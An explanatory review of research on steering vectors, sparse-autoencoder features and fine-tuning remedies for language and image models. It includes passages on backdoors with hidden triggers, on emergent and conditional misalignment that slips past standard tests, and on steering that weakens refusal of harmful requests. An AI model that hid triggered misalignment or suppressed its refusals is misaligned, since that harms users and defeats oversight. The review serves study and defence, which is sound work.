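Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same trait, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and traits that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. So no single direction could be called the model's representation of the trait, and rewording the training prompts didn't fix the unreliability. Braun's explanation is that adding a fixed vector is too simple when a model represents a behaviour non-linearly. The evidence for this is indirect, because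 it consists of correlations across traits in one model.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives more direct evidence that models can respond to directions in complicated ways. In a common version of the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions, pushing further along a direction produces more of the same concept, and adding two directions together produces both concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

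These vectors were found by deliberately searching for odd behaviour, so an average of activation differences may well behave more simply. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that nobody has given a defensible definition of a natural direction. Although the experiments don't show that most directions act this way, they do show that a vector's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another, and that two vectors tested separately need to be tested again together.

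### Effects outside the original test

Researchers often make and test steering vectors with multiple-choice questions, which differ from most of what people ask a model to do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters for risk-taking. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. They compared nine ways of making the vector on four open models. The models' reports about their risk-taking and their behavior in the task depended on largely separate directions. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore barely change its decisions.

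Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), when they steered 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

The same experiment suggests that a direction a probe can read isn't necessarily useful for steering. The researchers took a probe direction built from six questions Anthropic had used to detect models with backdoors, and pushing along it worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user worried about a backdoor usually won't know the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

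Adding a vector can also change traits that nobody meant to change. In 2024, Anthropic steered a model with SAE features related to social bias and found that features that seemed to concern gender could also significantly affect age bias. However, one feature related to neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little loss in the capabilities tested.

Side effects on safety are more worrying. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models along traits such as openness, most of which have no obvious connection with refusing harmful requests. Steering still changed how readily the models complied with such requests, sometimes substantially and in either direction, and the effect was hard to predict from a trait's name.

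A vector's direction better predicted its effect on safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Vectors that pointed partly along this direction made the models safer, and those that pointed partly against it made them less safe. In the setting where the effect was clearest, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in safety effects in every model but the smallest. Removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect on safety.

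This is one of the better arguments for looking inside a model before steering it. A developer who knows the refusal direction can check a new vector against it in advance and get an idea of how to repair it. A careful developer would run the steered model on a set of harmful requests anyway. That baseline test would reveal the problem, but on its own it wouldn't show which part of the vector to remove.

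### Do more interpretable features steer better?

SAEs let researchers steer a model without contrasting examples. A researcher who wants a model to talk about cake can look for a feature labelled "cake" and add its direction. If features with clear labels also had the most predictable effects, better interpretations would lead to better control.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 30 for each of three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had a dictionary of roughly 16,000 features, of which about 50 were active on each token at the sparsest level and about 820 at the densest.

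A language model described each feature from 15 passages and then predicted which of 14 new passages would activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. A fairly good score is easy to get because ten of the 14 passages were random, and a rarely active feature will be inactive in most of them. Always predicting "inactive" for such a feature would be right about 71% of the time.

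To score steering, they added each feature's direction while the model followed ordinary instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five instructions and measured the result on five others. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), whether it was relevant to the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The steering score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

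or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions cake scores 0, and so does a string of repetitions of the word "cake". The scoring therefore penalises a push that is too weak as well as one that is too strong.

Wang and colleagues averaged each SAE's interpretability and steering scores over 100 features, then compared every pair of SAEs. They measured association with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, and found a value of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

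The association was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared or possibly reversed for the two densest groups, at −0.22 and −0.05. It also varied between models, from 0.22 for the smaller Gemma to 0.46 for Qwen. Because these figures are averages over features, they show that SAEs with more readable features tend to steer a little better, but not whether the clearly labelled features within an SAE are the ones to use for steering.

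### A selection rule that ignores meaning

Many features have little effect on a model's output however hard a researcher pushes them. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to find the ones that do. They gave each model the neutral opening "From my experience," and measured how much amplifying a feature tenfold changed the model's confidence in its next token. If p is the probability of the most likely token, the change is

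ΔC = −log p (with the feature amplified) − (−log p (without)).

For instance, if the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, −log p falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so ΔC is −1.39. The rule picks the features with the largest changes in either direction, regardless of what they mean or even which token becomes more likely.

These are the average steering scores, out of a possible 2, for all features, for those chosen by an earlier rule based on a feature's effect on the output, and for those chosen by the new rule:

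| Features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier selection rule | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their rule improved steering by 52.52% on average over the earlier one. The gains calculated from the scores in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may be an average of the gains for individual SAEs, which would give more weight to those that started with very low scores. The new rule may also have had an advantage, because the researchers chose the subset size that steered best for each SAE and then used the same size for the earlier rule.

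Even so, both rules raised the scores by a factor of about two or more, so a feature's measured effect on the output is a useful guide for choosing which features to steer with. But selection doesn't improve the features it leaves out, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer a particular concept whose feature wasn't selected.

The study claims that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, but its evidence shows only that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection. The correlation that fell to about zero (−0.069, with an interval of −0.202 to 0.067) is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still steers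 twice as well. The result therefore leaves open whether more readable features are useless for steering once the ineffective ones are gone.

### Describing what a feature causes

That interpretability score concerns when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on what the feature does to later computation. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary result published in May by members of Anthropic's interpretability team, shows how much these can differ. Its features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs instead of rebuilding an activation.

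When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to be about green responded. Both were active on similar text, and the words each promoted most directly were all related to green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

The researchers found the difference by looking at the later features each one connects to. They ranked these by connection strength, weighted by how often the two features are active together. The effective feature connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The ineffective one connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. This led the researchers to ask for the hex value of green while suppressing the previously ineffective feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

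Here an explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a different kind of prompt, which is what advocates of interpretability hope for, but this is a single example that the researchers chose. For a broader test, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to steer the model. The effective feature's rank is scaled from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5.

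| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| That text and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based on the text that activates a feature were barely better than guessing. Adding the later connections helped, but the rankings were still far from reliable. The sample was small, with only ten groups, and these were unusually hard because the researchers had picked features that looked alike.

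Single neurons may be easier to describe by their effects. A neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it acts like a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revisits the usual objection that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs by examining what neurons add to the model's computation. It reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

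One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easier to understand than its inputs, because the two contexts have little in common and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap also steered open models by adding these output vectors to their activations. This worked about as well as trained methods, without needing an SAE or labelled examples. The neurons were weaker as detectors, which fits the results on the two green features, because detection depends on when a neuron is active and steering depends on what it adds. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

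### Prompting and fine-tuning

Most of these comparisons are between steering methods. Wang and colleagues took their steering score from AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, which also included prompting and fine-tuning. Asking for a concept in the prompt was the most effective way to get it into the output, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with SAE features was not competitive.

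Later work has improved steering without overturning that ranking. Wang and colleagues' best average score was 0.399 out of 2, and their main comparison has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline. Hewitt points to studies in which vectors trained by gradient descent steered better than differences of averages and did less damage to the text. This improvement comes from optimising the vector for its effect, which doesn't require knowing what the direction represents. If prompting still outperforms trained steering methods, it also outperforms single neurons that only match those methods.

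Steering has practical advantages over fine-tuning. According to Braun, it usually needs less data, leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes few resources to apply, and developers can combine it with a prompt. Goel and colleagues instead use it to find out which features are responsible for a behaviour. In one audit, they steered with several features that all seemed to concern desperation, which a prompt couldn't have separated, and only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 act badly in a test scenario. Its connections had suggested that it involved acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to involve only discussing it.

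AxBench also provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. It uses ordinary requests and tests whether steering can insert a concept such as cake, not whether it can prevent a mistake. A vector could do badly on that test and still be the best way to correct an error that appears only in unusual contexts. To show this, researchers would have to fit the vector on one kind of input and compare it with a written instruction on another. Tan and colleagues found that vectors don't always keep working when the prompt changes, which suggests that steering wouldn't easily outperform the instruction.

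In a recent favourable case, the aim was to correct a mistake. GPT-6 Astra wrote a short program that edited the weights of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and made it significantly better at mathematics. As ZhiW (2026) explains in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, the edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input:

h_new = h + (s · h) v.

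The fixed vector v sets the direction of the push, and s determines how strong it is for each activation. In the example at the start of this section, s = (−0.3, 0) would move the first input from (4, 2) to (1.6, 2) and the second from (5, 1) to (2, 1). Both then fall below the boundary at 2.5, because the input that starts further from the boundary gets a larger push. Training s instead of using Astra's choice improved the model further.

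Astra's success began with reading the small model's attempts at problems and confirming that the model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra then wrote short artificial texts with and without repetition and used the differences to find v. These texts worked substantially better than the model's own attempts, so the choice of contrasting examples can matter more than Braun's seven prompt types suggested. Astra identified the repetition by reading the model's output, and activations became useful only once Astra knew what to look for. The edit changes the weights, so it is permanent, as is removing a direction during training.

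## Removing an unwanted concept during fine-tuning of a language model

Steering has to correct a model's behaviour every time the model runs. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model can instead try to stop it from learning the unwanted behaviour. The best way is usually to improve the training data, for instance by adding photographs of cows on beaches. Interpretability may be more useful when no such data are available.

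### Training data that fit two rules

Marks, who made this point in the online exchange about sparse probes, explains it in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Ordinary training needs inputs and a way to judge the model's outputs on them. When developers have both, Marks expects it to beat methods that rely on understanding the model, including most uses of steering vectors. The exceptions are tasks where developers can't collect the right inputs or can't judge the outputs.

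If every chest X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one comes from another, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data could require moving sick patients between hospitals. Marks still advises developers to look for better data first. But in the exchange, Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of it to cases like the X-ray example.

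The difficulty is easy to see in a task that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used to test a remedy. A classifier has to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. Let p be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and let g be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. If the classifier computes

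score = a p + b g

and answers "nurse" when the score is positive, then p = g throughout the training data, and the score is always (a + b)p. Training can therefore settle the sum a + b but not the split. With a = 3 and b = 1, a male nurse scores 2. With a = 1 and b = 3, he scores −2 and the classifier calls him a professor, although the two versions agree on every training biography.

Most methods for dealing with spurious cues learn from examples where the cue and the right answer differ, for instance by giving them more weight, but this setting has no such examples.

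### Choosing features by hand

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method that identifies what a classifier relies on and lets a person remove whatever is irrelevant. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to predict profession, using only male professors and female nurses, then tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Before they applied SHIFT, the classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

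The researchers had trained SAEs on several parts of each layer. To measure how much the classifier relies on a feature with activation f, they asked how its loss L (−log of the probability it gives to the right label) would change if f were zero. Running the model again for each feature would take too long, so they estimated the change from the slope:

L(f = 0) − L ≈ −f × ∂L/∂f.

If f is 2 and the slope is −0.3, ablating the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier was relying on it. (They actually used the slope at ten points between 0 and f, which is more accurate.)

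This produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted words associated with women. They ablated those 55 and then, as an optional step, trained the classifier further on the same one-sided biographies. On the balanced set, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match the person's gender 50% of the time.

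| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Right profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
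| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck probe classifies a text using only how closely it matches a list of named concepts. It is the only competing method that, like SHIFT, uses no biographies of male nurses or female professors. SHIFT did clearly better than the probe, and with further training it was as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier did not relearn gender from the remaining features during the further training, even though gender still predicted every label.

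People also judged well which features to remove. Ablating the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set gave the same overall accuracy as ablating the features people chose, but lower accuracy for the worst-performing group. Neurons were so hard to interpret that the researchers gave up on sorting them by hand.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they had chosen gender as the cue and knew what to look for when they sorted the features. A doctor inspecting the pneumonia classifier, with no reason to suspect that the hospital was a cue, might see a feature that responds to one hospital's image style and think it responds to a sign of illness.

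### Deleting the words instead

A simpler method also works on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training a linear probe on them at Pythia's first layer. The probe reached 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% for the worst group. This method needs no SAE and no labels beyond those SHIFT had.

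The result depends on the layer. At the fourth layer, where Marks and colleagues put their classifier, deletion gave 86.5%. Someone with only the one-sided data might not know that the first layer is better. But the task evidently needs little beyond individual words, because with another model, a probe that used only the vectors looked up for each word reached 92.7% after deletion.

SHIFT seems to have worked largely at the level of words. Ten of its 55 features came from the point just after Pythia looks up each token's vector. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when ablating the other 45.

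So the experiment is no longer evidence that SAEs can do something simpler methods can't. It still shows that ablating the chosen features removes a classifier's dependence on a cue, a result that wasn't guaranteed. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected, which weakens the case that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but maintains that the argument about missing data still holds.

That argument seems fair, although it now has less experimental support. A commenter on the word-deletion post worried that SHIFT might work only where it amounts to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter also noted that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing what to delete. The most informative test would use a cue that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one.

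### Ablating a direction while the model learns

SHIFT edits a classifier. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT; Casademunt, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a language model as it learns. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains how CAFT works. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally, runs the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The principal components of these differences are the main directions in which training changed the model's activations. SAE features can be used instead of principal components. A person or a language model reads the passages that produce the strongest activations along each direction and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept.

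The developer then fine-tunes the original model again while ablating those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, each activation h becomes

h_new = h − (h · v) v.

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h · v is 2. The new activation is (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. With several directions at right angles to each other, the formula subtracts the component along each one.

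The ablation also affects what the model learns. Training adjusts earlier layers using the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss. The gradient passes back through the same formula, so a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0). The later layers can't use the activation's component along v, and the earlier layers get no signal to change it. After training, the developer turns off the ablation and the model runs as usual.

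Marks reports that Casademunt and colleagues first applied the technique to multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, and that it then worked on a problem called emergent misalignment.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model fine-tuned on a narrow task can start to behave badly elsewhere, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, after training on insecure code, it may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The content of the training answers seems to be responsible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models trained on harmful answers with 104 controls trained on harmless answers to the same prompts, and the controls hardly changed on average. The one clear exception was a 14-billion-parameter model trained on secure code.

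According to Marks, CAFT can produce a model that still learns to write insecure code but is, in the best result, ten times less misaligned than one trained normally.

Emergent misalignment is convenient for testing such methods, but the relevant data aren't missing, because anyone can ask the fine-tuned model general questions and see the harmful answers. The researchers impose the restriction themselves by leaving the training data unchanged. By Marks's argument, ordinary methods should therefore be strong competitors.

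### Who decides what to ablate

Riché and colleagues used a language model in place of human judgement in their version of CAFT. They took five candidate directions at each of three layers. For each direction, the model read the 20 passages that most strongly activated each end, described what they had in common, and scored from 0 to 100 how well this description matched a written definition of the unwanted concept. The researchers ablated directions that scored at least 70.

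This can go wrong because passages that share one property usually share others. If all 20 contain reckless investment tips, the direction might represent recklessness, investment or a confident tone. Ablating a direction for investment would make the intended task harder to learn and would not remove the recklessness. If no direction scores high enough, the model trains as usual. Somebody also has to identify the unwanted concept, and could define it wrongly.

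Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose features by what they do instead of by description. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and listed the SAE features that had changed most. They kept a feature only if steering with it made the original model misaligned and steering the other way made the misaligned copy behave better. The 20 best features went into a penalty on further fine-tuning. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

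max(0, z − z_base)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z_base is its activation in the original. A rise from 1 to 1.5 therefore adds 0.25, and a fall adds nothing.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice made 40% of answers to held-out general questions misaligned, compared with none before. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one brought incoherence close to normal, with 3% of answers misaligned. Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the training data covered other subjects. Across six subjects, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice 4.14% less often in relative terms. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had no effect or only a partial one, so the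 causal test was useful for choosing which features to penalise.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), the misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty and frozen later layers. Copying the original model's activations at the penalised layer into the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment again, so the harmful signal was present at or before that layer. They searched that layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. This fits Amodei's warning about training on the outputs of interpretability tools, since the model learned a different way to represent what the penalty covered.

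### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering does the opposite of ablation. The developer adds the unwanted concept's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits.

Adding a trait during training can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose fitting the training answers requires a position of 5 along an "evil" direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would move it to 5. If the developer adds a vector that shifts the model by 4, the model already fits the data, so training leaves it at 1, where it stays when the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds 6 instead, training pushes the model down to about −1.

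Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found signs of this pushback in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and measured the direction in which training pushed the model's activations. The push was slightly towards the evil vector without steering (average cosine 0.012) and slightly away from it with steering (−0.021).

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses the same idea as preventative steering without changing activations. The developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. A language model rated how evil the resulting models were from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 after preventative steering and 31.6 after inoculation prompting. The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a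 vector for sycophancy left 95%.

Both methods also suppressed harmless behaviour. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, a normally trained model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. This fell to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation prompting. Settings strong enough to block nearly all the malicious behaviour also blocked the capitals.

Preventative steering was less dependable than inoculation prompting across traits and models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left an evil score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation prompting. It reduced hallucination scores only from 99.3 to 86.0 in one Qwen model and from 99.2 to 98.5 in another. Steering had its clearest advantage when the model was already malicious. After further training on malicious data, the model's score was 61 points lower with steering than without it, while inoculation prompts made a difference of less than 1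 point.

Grant and colleagues also used the original model's activations to predict, correctly, that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector wouldn't protect against evil behaviour. However, one of the hallucination vectors failed even though the same measurement had looked favourable for it.

In one experiment that is also relevant to CAFT, they removed only the training signal along the evil direction and left the activations unchanged. The model still became almost as malicious as before (a score of 89.6 instead of 90.0). Forcing the signal to point away from evil reduced the score to 0.5, but doing so for longer made the model incoherent. This isn't a direct test of CAFT, which also removes the activations along its directions, but blocking what a model learns along one direction is evidently not always enough.

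### Comparing the methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did for the same loss of in-domain performance. It also did better than run-time steering and a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. But the behaviour they wanted to keep, bad advice on one subject, was narrow. Riché and colleagues point out that in such tests any method that stops a model from generalising looks good. The test that showed a tenfold reduction with CAFT has the same weakness, because writing insecure code is also a narrow skill.

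Riché and colleagues therefore required a wanted trait to generalise while an unwanted one did not. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to speak French on other subjects without becoming misaligned. They ran nine such tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. CAFT and the output penalty did worst on average, while preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered better compromises between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

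This is the broadest comparison of CAFT with other methods here, but it isn't an exact replication. Riché and colleagues took the candidate directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait, rather than from one trained on the task. They expected this to help because the directions would concern only the unwanted trait, but it may have hurt CAFT.

The paper's own method gave the best compromises, although the margins of error are too wide to show by how much. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait, attaches the adapter while the model learns the task, and then discards it. An adapter with random weights did nothing useful. The adapter has to produce the right trait, but the method works without anyone knowing how the adapter represents that trait, so this result doesn't count as a success for interpretability.

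Methods that act on activations had an advantage over prompts on three of the nine tests, where no instruction could bring out the unwanted trait. In one, the trait was a cipher the model didn't yet know. On these three tests, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods and CAFT did slightly better. Preventative steering worked in two of them, and adapters worked in all three.

### Stopping early and changing the data

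Some remedies don't require access to activations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping fine-tuning early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept over 90% of task performance. Early stopping failed with reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and developers couldn't separate it from learning the task.

The difference between medical advice and code may be related to how closely the training data resemble the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activation in the original model is from the average activation for the training prompts. In all twelve settings tested, more distant prompts drew fewer misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A developer could use this distance before training to decide which questions to test most thoroughly, without interpreting any of the directions.

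Developers can also delete the examples that show the unwanted trait, which *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes as a direct way to limit unwanted generalisation. This works if only some examples show it. In the nurses and professors data, every example contains the spurious cue, so filtering would leave nothing to train on.

Adding good data has less predictable effects. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), first fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless tasks reduced the average misalignment that later training caused. But when the later training was on risky financial advice, first training on correct financial or medical advice made the misalignment worse.

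A remedy may also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good answers afterwards and inoculation prompting could all produce models that passed standard tests but were still broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain triggers. With inoculation prompting, the trigger can be an innocent instruction that resembles the one used in training. Riché and colleagues found that even telling a model not to show the unwanted trait could bring it out. They saw no new triggers of this kind with the simplest version of their adapters, either in prompts they wrote or in a search by an AI auditor, though they regard the auditor's result as weak evidence.

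## Fine-tuning an image model while preserving its features

The previous section covered methods for preventing fine-tuning from adding something unwanted to a language model. With image models, researchers often worry instead that fine-tuning will remove a useful ability. A model trained on a wide range of pictures may already handle drawings and unusual photographs, but it can lose some of that ability when a developer trains it further on ordinary photographs.

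### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both encoders. OpenAI trained them together on images and captions from the web, so that an image's vector points in a similar direction to its caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions.

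This makes it possible to classify pictures without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The researcher puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a schooner" and encodes the phrase. If wₖ is the result for class k, scaled to length 1, and x is the activation that the image encoder outputs for a picture, then

score for class k = wₖ · x / ‖x‖

and the class with the highest score is the answer. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, with "schooner" at (0.8, 0.6) and "pirate ship" at (0, 1). A picture at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 for "schooner" and 0.8 for "pirate ship", so CLIP calls it a schooner.

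A developer with labelled photographs can raise the accuracy by training the image encoder and the wₖ on them. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, did this with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They then tested the result on four other sets of pictures with ImageNet classes: renditions such as paintings and toys, unusual photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, sketches, and new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. These are the accuracies in per cent, including those of several remedies:

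| Method | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Renditions | Unusual photographs | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Averaged weights | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
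| Principal-component penalty | 82.6 | 73.6 | 53.1 | 78.7 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 64.6 |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and nearly 10 on the new photographs, but lowered it by about 6 points each on renditions and unusual photographs. The average fell only slightly, because the gain on new photographs nearly offset the losses. A larger CLIP model's average fell further, from 72.0% to 65.2%, and its accuracy on sketches fell from 59.6% to 54.4%.

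This likely happens because fine-tuning rewards only correct answers on ImageNet photographs. If fur texture is enough to tell two dog breeds apart in those photographs, the encoder can stop computing the animal's outline without losing accuracy on them, but a sketch provides only the outline. The four test sets are out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but probably less so relative to CLIP's original training data, since the web contains many drawings. A remedy may therefore only need to preserve what CLIP already computes.

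Plain fine-tuning changes the model's activations substantially. Morelli and colleagues trained an SAE on the original CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, and it left 22% of the variance unexplained. On the fine-tuned model's activations, the same SAE's squared error was 1.28 times the variance, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Only 19% of the features active for a picture were the same as before fine-tuning.

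### A penalty on new features

Their method, SAE-FT, tries to prevent this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The SAE has 2,048 features, of which exactly 16 are active for each picture, and it stays fixed during fine-tuning. Let x₀ be a picture's activation in the original model and x its activation in the model being trained, and let gᵢ and fᵢ be the strengths of feature i in the two. With dᵢ for the feature's direction, the penalty is

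λ₁ ‖(x − x₀) − Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ) dᵢ‖² + λ₂ (1/2,048) Σ |fᵢ|,

where the second sum covers only features that were inactive in the original (gᵢ = 0).

The first term penalises any change in the activation that the features don't account for. Morelli and colleagues describe it as keeping changes within the span of the SAE's dictionary. In fact 2,048 directions would normally span the whole space of 512 numbers, so the span alone would restrict nothing. Rearranging the term shows what it does restrict. If x̂ and x̂₀ are the SAE's rebuilt versions of the two activations, it equals

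λ₁ ‖(x − x̂) − (x₀ − x̂₀)‖²,

so the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild has to stay as it was.

The second term penalises features that fine-tuning switches on. Because the number of active features is fixed at 16, each newly active feature displaces an old one. The model can make the original 16 stronger or weaker without incurring this penalty.

The original CLIP mistook a test picture of a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest feature was number 595, which responds to schooners, followed by number 1898, which responds to pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the pirate ship feature was stronger and the model classified the picture correctly, but the schooner feature was still active. Suppose the schooner feature's strength fell from 5 to 3 and the pirate ship feature's rose from 4 to 6. SAE-FT does not penalize this change as long as the rest of the activation stays the same,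 but a penalty on squared distance, λ‖x − x₀‖², would. If the two feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8.

### Where the gain comes from

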